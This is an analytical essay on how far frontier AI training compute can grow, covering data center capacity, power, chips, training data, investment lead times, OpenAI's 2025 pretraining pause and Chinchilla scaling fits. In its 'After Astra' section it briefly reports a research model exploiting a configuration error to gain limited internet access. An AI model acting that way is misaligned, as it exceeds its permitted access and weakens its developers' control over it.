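The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. If SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) used the whole site for one training run, at 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, it could reach ten times Grok 4's compute in a little over three months and 10²⁸ FLOP in a little over six. The hardware for the next tenfold increase therefore already exists in one place, but SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and all three have other uses for the chips.

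### Why runs do not simply last longer

A developer short of chips could extend a training run to two years, but the run would depend on methods and hardware from the day it started, while a rival who waited could use better ones. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms improve about threefold and the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35.

Suppose two runs must finish on the same day. The longer one has more time to compute, but it starts earlier, so each unit of time is worth less. For a run of *L* years, the effective compute is proportional to

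*L* × e^(−*rL*), where *r* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4

Effective compute is largest when *L* = 1/*r*, or 0.715 years (the 8.6 months in the table above). By the same formula, a two-year run gives only about half the effective compute of a six-month run that starts eighteen months later and finishes on the same day.

The formula also reduces the estimated benefit of training for longer. Extending a run from 90 days to 8.6 months nearly triples the raw operations but increases effective compute by only about 50 percent. A six-month run gets within 6 percent of the best possible result, so a developer that wants its model sooner loses little by stopping there.

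Both rates of improvement are uncertain, particularly the one for algorithms, which could be from twofold to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's interval for the longest worthwhile run is therefore 6.1 to 14.2 months. Frontier runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and at that pace they would reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Some developers may already have reached it. Epoch AI's model assumes smooth progress. Epoch AI also thinks that developers can add new chips partway through a run, which weakens the penalty for starting early but doesn't remove it, because developers who buy chips today can't spend the same money on better ones next year.

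### One site or several

Once training runs stop getting longer, a developer needs more chips working together to keep scaling at the old pace. The simplest arrangement is to put the chips on one site, where the connections are short and fast.

In June 2026, Epoch AI found from satellite images, permits and company statements that the record for computing capacity on a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the record grows 3.3-fold a year, or tenfold in 23 months. The trend comes from only ten data points at five sites. When Epoch AI varied the figures to reflect errors in the data, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

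| Site | User | Date | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | xAI at the time | September 2024 | 100,000 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | June 2025 | 300,000 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | March 2026 | 690,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | May 2026 | 760,000 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | November 2026 | 1.5 million |
| Goodnight | Google DeepMind | October 2027 (planned) | 2.0 million |
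| QTS Cedar Rapids | not listed | November 2027 (planned) | 3.5 million |
| Meta Hyperion | Meta | January 2028 (planned) | 3.7 million |

Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. In June it put Colossus 2 at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and its later figure is 1.5 million. By the later figure, Google's Goodnight would be only a third larger than Colossus 2, which suggests the largest sites will grow even less over this period than the June figure implied. Meanwhile, a developer could still enlarge its runs by using more of an existing site.

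Plans for individual sites change quickly. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, eleven times what the largest site could do in December 2025. Six months later, Epoch AI listed the Wisconsin site as reaching 890,000 H100-equivalents in February 2027, with no further expansion after that. This is less than two and a half times the capacity of the largest site when Lee wrote. The sites planned for late 2027 could slip in the same way, and Epoch AI considers delays more likely than early openings.

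A developer can also train a model across several sites. Each site trains a copy on its own share of the data, and the copies exchange updates over long-distance links. According to Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin had about 740,000 and 450,000 H100-equivalents by mid-2026, and OpenAI could use both alongside Microsoft. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, reaches a million in November, according to the same list. The three sites together could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ operations on 16-bit numbers in 8.6 months.

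Long-distance links are unlikely to prevent developers from training a model across several data centers. In a 2024 study of the limits to scaling, Epoch AI estimated that connections of 4 to 20 petabits per second, in line with the trend for existing data centers, would support runs of at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI also thought that Google had probably trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers. But in June 2026 clusters of several campuses were still uncommon, and developers had demonstrated them only below the largest scale. Engineers would therefore have to solve new problems during a very expensive run, as they would have had to in 2020 to train a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3.

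### Power, chips and text

The 2024 study asked what would be technically feasible by 2030, and estimated the largest run that each limit would allow.

| Limit | Assumed supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power on one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across regions | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
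| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second. Latency, the delay in each step of training, matters only for runs hundreds of times larger than 10²⁸ FLOP. More chips cannot remove this delay because each step has to wait for the one before.

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used 16,000 H100 chips, each needing about 1,700 watts including its share of cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. The larger run would take 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more efficient by 2030, 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long, which together reduce the power needed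 by a factor of 24. The larger run would therefore need roughly 200 times as much power as Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts.

A run of 10²⁸ FLOP is a twentieth of that size and needs much less power. The largest data centers are now approaching a gigawatt, and Colossus 2 could complete such a run in just over six months. Power becomes a problem for the tenfold increase after that. According to the September 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest single site doubles only every ten months, so it takes 33 months to grow tenfold. Computing capacity has grown faster than power because newer chips perform more computation per watt.

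Data centers that need several gigawatts are hard to supply with power. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said that places for a one-gigawatt data center existed but that finding one for five gigawatts would be difficult. Two utilities challenged Amazon's plan to take 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and wanted to limit it to 300. The most recent American power stations above three gigawatts took about five years to build. Epoch AI estimates that a developer could get more power if it planned three to five years ahead and paid for new gas or solar plants.

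Chip production is still growing, though more slowly than just after ChatGPT's release. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5 times a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips appear in the sales figures. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. One quarter of TPU shipments therefore provides nearly twice the computing power needed to complete a run of 10²⁸ FLOP in 8.6 months.

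Text may run short sooner. Nesov argues that mixture-of-experts models, which now dominate, need far more text than older designs. Meta found that a model using all its parameters on every token did best with about 40 tokens per parameter at Llama's scale. A model that uses an eighth of its parameters on each token does best with about three times as many tokens per parameter in use, and one that uses a thirty-second does best with about six times as many. By the usual rule for training compute, at 10²⁸ FLOP the model using an eighth would do best with about 450 trillion tokens, and the model using a thirty-second with about 630 trillion.

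The largest datasets developers had disclosed by early 2025 were 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Experiments suggest that repeating a dataset up to five times is nearly as good as having five times as much new text, so 40 trillion tokens could be nearly as useful as 200 trillion. One reader objected that those experiments used less than a trillion tokens, and that a huge dataset may already explain the same facts many times, in which case repeating it would help less. Nobody in that discussion had test results at the larger scale.

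Epoch AI's much higher estimate of the data supply starts from the whole indexed web, which Epoch put at 500 trillion words, and adds images, audio and video. Nesov starts from text that developers have selected for training. His figures are more relevant to the next tenfold step, because a developer can't assume that the web text it discarded is as useful as the text it kept. But a shortage of text wouldn't prevent the run. The developer could train a larger model on less text than would be ideal, add video, or use more of the compute for the reinforcement learning stage, where the model writes its own training text. If these substitutes worked less well, the same number of operations would improve the model less.

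### Competition for the same chips

A company's chips also have to run experiments and serve customers, so the table assumes that only a third of them are available to train a new model. It gives Epoch AI's median estimates of the computing capacity five developers used at the end of 2025, and how long each would have needed to train a model with ten times Grok 4's training compute. The times assume 40 percent utilization and 16-bit numbers. Using 8-bit numbers would halve the training times.

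| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 (90% interval) | Time for 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 8 months |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | 9 months |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | 12 months |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | 14 months |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | 23 months |

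A third is a generous share, since customers and experiments take up most of OpenAI's hardware. Experiments are hard to postpone because the developer uses them to decide whether the large run is worth starting. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, said on a podcast quoted by Transformer that a laboratory wants to be sure it has "algorithmically got the right thing" before it commits to the large run. At the end of 2025, then, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have made the tenfold increase within about nine months using 16-bit numbers, and only by devoting an unusually large share of their fleets to one model.

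The same run should be much easier a year later. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) expected roughly the same growth in 2026. With four times the chips, OpenAI could do the run in about two months on a third of its fleet, or in about eight months on a twelfth. In Jones's terms, this is a hardware overhang, except that the chips are already in use, so using them for training means turning away customers or delaying other research.

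That cost has been rising. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and the rental price of chips had risen about 30 percent that year. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. SpaceXAI evidently preferred that income, at least for a while, to training a larger model of its own on the same chips.

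The leading developers can still grow faster than the supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's total triples, a share of 20 percent doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80 percent within five. After that, the two companies can grow only as fast as the chip supply. Epoch AI calls its figures for individual companies tentative and this calculation a naive illustration, but even a large error in the starting share would change when they reach that limit by only a year or two.

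### Longer lead times

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argued that growth would slow even if no physical limit stopped it. Larger projects take longer to build, so investors wait longer to learn whether a project paid off. Edelman and Ho estimated how the *lead time*, the time from deciding on a project to deploying the model it produces, grows with the amount invested.

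| What the project needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

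From this they estimated that every tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of computing hardware adds about a year to the lead time, though later in the article they treat eight months as the central figure and four as plausible. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, somebody would build a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or around 2035 with the longer lead times.

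The argument assumes that investors proceed in stages, paying for a tenfold increase and seeing what the resulting model earns before deciding about the next one. In principle they could pay for a thousandfold increase at once, and an economic model called GATE implies that the world should already be investing $25 trillion in AI, though Edelman and Ho call that result dubious. Nobody knows what a much larger model will earn, and when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centers in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. If each stage took two years from decision to result, compute could grow by a factor of at most 3.2 a year. The limit would be 2.2 with three-year stages and 1.6 with five-year stages.

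In practice, companies start the next stage before the current one finishes. Epoch AI's records of Meta's Hyperion site begin in December 2024, ten months before its smaller predecessor, Prometheus, had any computing capacity. Investors may also learn before deployment from benchmarks or the revenue of existing models. Both make the ceiling looser than in the simple calculation.

Lead times can also shrink. xAI built the first phase of Colossus, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes one to two years. It had first tried to work with Oracle's cloud service, but bought its own chips because that was quicker. Colossus 2 also grew quickly. Epoch AI's first record of the site, from February 2025, shows no working chips, and by April 2026 the site had 560,000 H100-equivalents. Edelman and Ho regard the first Colossus as an astonishing exception, but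 two such projects by the same company suggest that the typical lead time partly reflects how urgently the builder works. Governments could shorten the process further, and developers can apply for permits before they have secured funding.

Spending has sped up since the article appeared. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, in line with growth of about fourfold a year. The article cited Hyperion as an example of a long lead time, with completion in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects the site to hold 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Epoch AI puts the usual time to build a gigawatt data center at 2.1 years, near the low end of the range in the table. So far the evidence is against an early slowdown. It is weaker evidence about the next stage, because companies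 decided a year or two ago on most of the buildings that open in 2026, and the factories that would supply a $300 billion project take even longer.

The argument is weaker for the next tenfold increase in the size of training runs, because Edelman and Ho applied it to a laboratory's total stock of hardware. They expected training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for another one to two years as developers moved a larger share of their chips to training.

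### The 2030 estimate and the money

Epoch AI's central estimate in 2024 was that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of 2030. This would be as large a step from GPT-4 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2. Reaching that scale from Grok 4 requires training compute to grow only about threefold a year, so the estimate allows for a considerable slowdown.

Plans for 2028 are roughly compatible with it. If Meta used all of Hyperion for 8.6 months from January 2028, it could perform about 3 × 10²⁸ operations on 16-bit numbers or nearly 7 × 10²⁸ on 8-bit ones. The fivefold trend would reach about 9 × 10²⁸ by then. To reach the 2030 figure, a developer would still need three to six times as much computing power, from a larger site or from several sites together.

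A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs 11 to 22 million H100-equivalents for 8.6 months, depending on the number format. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If OpenAI's fleet grew 2.5-fold each year, well below its recent pace, the company would have nearly 70 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2029. A quarter of those could finish the run in 2030 if the run used 8-bit numbers for most of its calculations.

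The cost is harder to accommodate. The 2024 study noted that scaling to this level would take hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not address whether anyone would choose to invest that much. Spending on AI chips and data centers is now approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. Each year, a dollar spent on chips buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before, so for new capacity to grow 2.5 times a year, spending has to grow about 1.7 times. Three more years of that growth would bring annual spending to nearly $5 trillion in 2029.

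In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, the companies paying for this, would together invest more than the cash from their operations in the third quarter, and would then have to borrow or draw on reserves. In its August case study of Anthropic, Epoch still judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That seems right for a step to 5 × 10²⁷ or 10²⁸ FLOP, because the chips and buildings are already in place or under construction.

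Nesov expects funding to become the limit slightly later. He estimates that OpenAI's Abilene site costs $22–28 billion, and that a training system on the same trend would cost $140 billion in 2028 and could train a model with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. He considers that cost borderline plausible. A 2030 system would cost $770 billion, and he doubts that anyone would pay for it unless AI had become far more valuable by then. If spending stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as chips became cheaper, which he estimates at 1.4 times a year. A tenfold increase would then take almost seven years.

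A reader of Nesov's post thought this too pessimistic, because chipmakers would cut their large profit margins once demand stopped rising, and factories would continue to expand. The reader estimated that chip production would grow by a factor of 1.3 a year and that the chips themselves would improve by a factor of 1.2. Together these give 1.56 a year, or a tenfold increase in about five years. Nesov replied that lower margins could cut the cost of a training system by at most 60 percent, and only once. He expected the next 2,000-fold increase to take 22 years, and this saving would shorten that by less than three.

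## Why did pretraining growth pause in 2025, and did it resume?

A developer can also train a smaller model than its chips and money allow because it prefers to use them for something else. OpenAI apparently did this in 2025. GPT-5, its flagship model released that August, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released in February. No earlier GPT model had used less compute than its predecessor.

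The trouble began with Orion, OpenAI's code name for a large successor to GPT-4. In November 2024 Bloomberg reported, as quoted in Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, that OpenAI had finished a first round of training in September, and that Orion had missed its performance target and did badly on coding questions it had not been trained on. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, sources told The Information that Orion improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, and was better with language but not consistently better at programming. Bloomberg wrote that three leading companies were seeing diminishing returns. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and perhaps the best-known advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining had leveled off.

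OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI found the model worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and regarded this as "a big disaster".

Meanwhile, xAI continued to set records for training compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 3 and Grok 4 each used more than twenty times as much compute as GPT-4. Growth paused among the models that people considered best. Most of these, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's compute, even two and a half years after GPT-4's release. At a growth rate of fivefold a year, compute would have increased 56-fold in that time.

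### Epoch AI's explanation

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the fullest account of OpenAI's choice. It reports that until about September 2024, most developers used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. Developers then introduced reasoning models, which learn in a reinforcement learning stage to work through a problem before they answer. With the new methods, tripling the compute for later training improved a model at least as much as tripling the compute for pretraining.

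Suppose a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train afterward. Tripling the pretraining would add $400 million, while tripling the later training would add $4 million. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods also let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance, so $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training would match the original model. These dollar amounts are illustrative. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than Grok 4, which it puts at about $500 million. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data, and the saving varies between benchmarks.

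Reinforcement learning improved models with little compute, but this only partly explains why OpenAI used a smaller base model, since it could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5 and gained from the larger model too. The methods were also new and needed many experiments, and in each experiment the model has to write many attempts. A larger model needs more compute for every token, so OpenAI could test fewer ideas in the same time. It also needed problems and practice environments in which software could grade the results, and these take time to design.

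OpenAI had little time because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Another pretraining run would have taken months, and reinforcement learning would still have had to follow. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI instead scaled up the later training of a smaller model as far as it could and released the result. The smaller model was also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered. OpenAI could also have produced a small model by training a large one first and using its output to train the small one (distillation).

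This account implies that the pause would be short. Epoch AI cites one estimate that developers were increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million in the example becomes $200 million after eight months, as much as the original pretraining, and $2 billion after a year. Once the two stages cost the same, tripling the later one is no longer cheaper than tripling pretraining. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, similarly argued that pretraining growth was on hold until reasoning, too, needed ever larger increases in compute for each further gain.

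Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It did not say which training stage would grow, so total compute could recover while pretraining stayed small. It also warned that a shortage of good text or practice environments might limit both stages, and that total compute is hard to define. For example, if a large model writes training text for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one.

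The claim about returns is based on rough measurements. The account of OpenAI's motives is an outsider's inference, as is the claim that GPT-5 used less compute, because OpenAI has not published a compute figure for either model.

### Too few chips, and other uses for them

OpenAI would have struggled to train a much larger model in early 2025 even if it had wanted to. Each numbered GPT model had taken roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that such a run would occupy at least 200,000 of them, probably more. On H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed, the run would take about 145 days with 200,000 chips, or 90 days with 320,000.

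One estimate is that inference uses 44 percent of OpenAI's compute. That would leave 280,000 chips for all research and training, too few for the 90-day run even if OpenAI stopped every experiment. You thought that tying up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible".

The hundredfold pattern was unsustainable anyway, because a hundredfold increase with a new model every two years requires computing power to grow tenfold a year, and OpenAI's fleet was growing about fourfold. At that rate, a hundredfold increase over GPT-4, released in March 2023, would take 3.3 years, until the summer of 2026. Data center size was also a constraint. According to Transformer, only xAI's Colossus was thought big enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on one site, and other developers would have had to link several sites.

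OpenAI still used the chips that it kept out of a larger final training run. Epoch AI estimates, from The Information's projections, that OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Even a $500 million final run would have cost only a tenth of the 2024 total. GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, although its final run was smaller.

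Grok 4 is some evidence that the experiments were worthwhile. xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result, and others suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. Comparing companies cannot establish that the experiments were worthwhile, however, because their models differ in much besides scale.

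### Had pretraining stopped paying?

A more pessimistic explanation is that larger pretraining runs had stopped bringing worthwhile improvements and that reinforcement learning hid this for a while. This fits a disappointing GPT-4.5 and a smaller GPT-5 just as well as Epoch AI's explanation does.

The reports about Orion support this reading less than they first appear to. GPT-4 took an estimated 65 times as much compute as GPT-3. Even if GPT-4.5 had used as much as Grok 4, it would have had only about 25 times GPT-4's compute, so the improvement would have been smaller even if the scaling law had not changed. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary of the reports on DeepLearning.AI's site, adds that Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training. The rest of the run could only quadruple the compute used by that point, so it was unlikely to produce another improvement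 as large as GPT-4's.

The results in programming are harder to explain away. Customers were paying for code, so a much larger model that did not reliably write better code was a poor investment. Pretraining could therefore have stopped being profitable for the company while still improving text prediction in line with the scaling law.

OpenAI has not published two kinds of internal evidence that would help decide the matter. The first is how GPT-4.5's error in predicting text compares with the error extrapolated from OpenAI's smaller models. If it was higher than expected, something went wrong with pretraining itself. The second is a comparison of a small and a large base model after the same reinforcement learning. If the large model did no better, the pessimists would be right about what matters commercially.

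Outsiders can infer why pretraining growth paused from what developers do when they have more chips. If larger pretraining runs no longer brought worthwhile gains, developers should have kept their base models small in 2026 and used the new chips for reinforcement learning and inference. They should have returned to larger pretraining runs if the obstacle had been time and chips.

Another possibility is that OpenAI wanted a larger base model sooner but had trouble building one. The research firm SemiAnalysis told clients in July 2026 that OpenAI had overcome its pretraining problems, according to *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. SemiAnalysis also believes that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all used base models from the time of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. OpenAI has never confirmed this. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg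 Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer suggested that a difficult start with Nvidia's new hardware may have delayed very large models and that it was working now. Brockman answered "Yes, yes", a brief agreement without details. If engineering problems caused part of the delay, Epoch AI's account makes the decision look more deliberate than it was.

### The larger models of 2026

OpenAI finished pretraining a model code-named Spud by March 2026, according to a report by The Information summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. The company decided to close its video app, Sora, partly to free computing capacity for Spud. On April 2, Brockman described Spud, which became GPT-5.5, as "a new pre-train", according to the web page *GPT 6*. OpenAI was evidently willing to train a new base model again. Neither source gives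 the model's size, and a new base model can be smaller than the old one.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview that April. The model apparently belongs to Capybara, a new tier that leaked Anthropic text had described as larger and more intelligent than the company's Opus models. "Larger" most naturally refers to parameters, which alone are not enough to calculate training FLOP. Anthropic attributed the model's improvement to advances by its human researchers and withheld the details, so the improvement is not good evidence of scale either.

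The figure of 10²⁷ FLOP sometimes cited for Mythos Preview's training compute comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, who speculated based on Anthropic's total compute. The figure is plausible, since Anthropic's New Carlisle site had about 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, which could perform 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilization. But this shows only that Anthropic could have trained such a model.

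If Greenblatt is right, Mythos Preview took about twice as much compute as Grok 4, well short of a tenfold increase over the previous record. If compute had grown fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would have reached 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by April 2026. The increase could have been much larger for Anthropic, since Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, used less than about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The compute of the Opus models in between is unknown.

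### How large was the Astra run?

OpenAI disclosed more about GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that the company called it its largest training run to date, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. Aidan Clark of OpenAI, quoted by Siegler, said that the company had "pre-trained" on that many GPUs there for the first time. The word "pre-trained" matters because a large reinforcement learning stage alone could also have made Astra the largest run. Brockman told Stratechery that it was OpenAI's first run anywhere on more than 100,000 GPUs, but he would not discuss the model's size or design. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "big bets" on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment but gives no compute figure.

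Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, identified the chips as Grace Blackwell. OpenAI's statements make clear that his figure of about 100,000 refers to GPUs. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) takes it to mean server racks, but each rack holds 72 GPUs, so the total would be 7.2 million, many times what the Texas site can hold.

The total also depends on the length of the run, the utilization and the number format. The table shows how much computation exactly 100,000 Blackwell GPUs could perform under different assumptions, using Nesov's figure for their peak speed. None of these totals comes from OpenAI.

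| Length of run | Utilization | Number format | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 30 percent | 16-bit | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 90 days | 40 percent | 16-bit | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| 8.6 months | 40 percent | 16-bit | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 8.6 months | 40 percent | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10²⁷ |

The highest total is more than eleven times the lowest. The lowest would mean Astra used slightly less compute than Grok 4, and the highest would mean it used nearly ten times as much. With somewhat more GPUs, the highest total would reach ten times Grok 4's compute.

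A comparison with GPT-4 points toward the lower half of the table. Leaked data analyzed by SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. Astra had at least four times as many chips, each with eight times the peak speed. With the same duration and utilization, it would have used 32 times as much compute, or nearly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But OpenAI may have trained Astra for longer, and Clark's GPU count covers only pretraining. Brockman said that much of the compute went into safety and alignment, but he didn't say how much or whether he counted experiments.

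OpenAI's pretraining very likely grew again in 2026, because the company called the run its largest and said it had pretrained on more chips than ever. This is good evidence against the strong claim that larger pretraining runs had stopped being worth the money, since OpenAI had seen GPT-4.5's full results and still chose to pay for a larger run. The disclosures do not establish a tenfold increase over either GPT-4.5 or Grok 4. They also do not show how much of Astra's improvement came from pretraining, because OpenAI changed the rest of its training as well.

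### After Astra

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It now bars internet access during frontier training. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2, but an 11-day pause that ended on October 1 began on September 20. Eleven days is about an eighth of a three-month training run, so the pause can hardly have delayed the next large increase in scale by much.

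OpenAI may already have been working on that step before it released Astra. SemiAnalysis wrote in the July memo to clients that OpenAI was developing a much larger model, code-named Doug. An X user who follows OpenAI closely then claimed that Doug was the company's largest pretraining project so far, separate from GPT-6, and would appear by November. 华尔街见闻 reports both claims but gives no compute figure or confirmation from OpenAI for either.

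Huang was firmer about the hardware, saying that OpenAI's next step was to bring 400,000 GPUs online, four times the number he gave for Astra. If these are also Blackwell chips and OpenAI uses all of them for one 16-bit training run at 40 percent utilization, they could perform ten times Grok 4's training compute in a little under five months. He did not say that OpenAI would use them that way. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that Sam Altman promised on December 1 that OpenAI's "next class of models" would help discover new science, but he did not indicate how much compute they would take.

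## How do developers predict a larger model's performance before training it?

Developers usually get one attempt at a training run that fills a data center for months. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI explained that it could not tune a model that large by repeated trials, so it needed training methods that behaved predictably at every size. Developers usually train a series of small models with the method they intend to use for the large one, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to the planned run. During that run, they compare the model's performance with the curve, and a clear departure suggests a fault in the data or the software.

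The curve usually predicts the *loss*, the standard measure of a model's error in predicting text. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The developer averages this over a large body of text. The loss would be 0 if the model gave every correct token a probability of 100 percent. A loss of 2 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct tokens was about 13.5 percent.

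### The formula and a worked example

The most widely used formula comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla work:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It is above zero because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. A/N^a is the added loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the added loss from the limited amount of training text. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

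Developers estimate the five constants from experiments because theory doesn't supply them. DeepMind trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and looked for the constants whose predicted losses best matched the measured ones. Fitting software adjusts a first guess until it can find no improvement, so a bad first guess can lead to a bad answer. According to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), the standard remedy is to run the fit from each of 4,500 guesses on a grid and keep the best result. Developers set the limits of the grid by rule of thumb.

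In 2024 a team at Epoch AI repeated the fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 245 of the runs from a chart in its paper, reading each loss from the color of a dot. They left out five outliers and obtained

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives

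L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

Now suppose that DeepMind had planned a model with ten times the compute. The fit puts the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, so parameters and tokens should each grow by the square root of ten, to 221 billion and 4.4 trillion:

L = 1.8172 + 0.0546 + 0.0493 = 1.9211

The table continues the calculation to slightly more than Grok 4's estimated compute.

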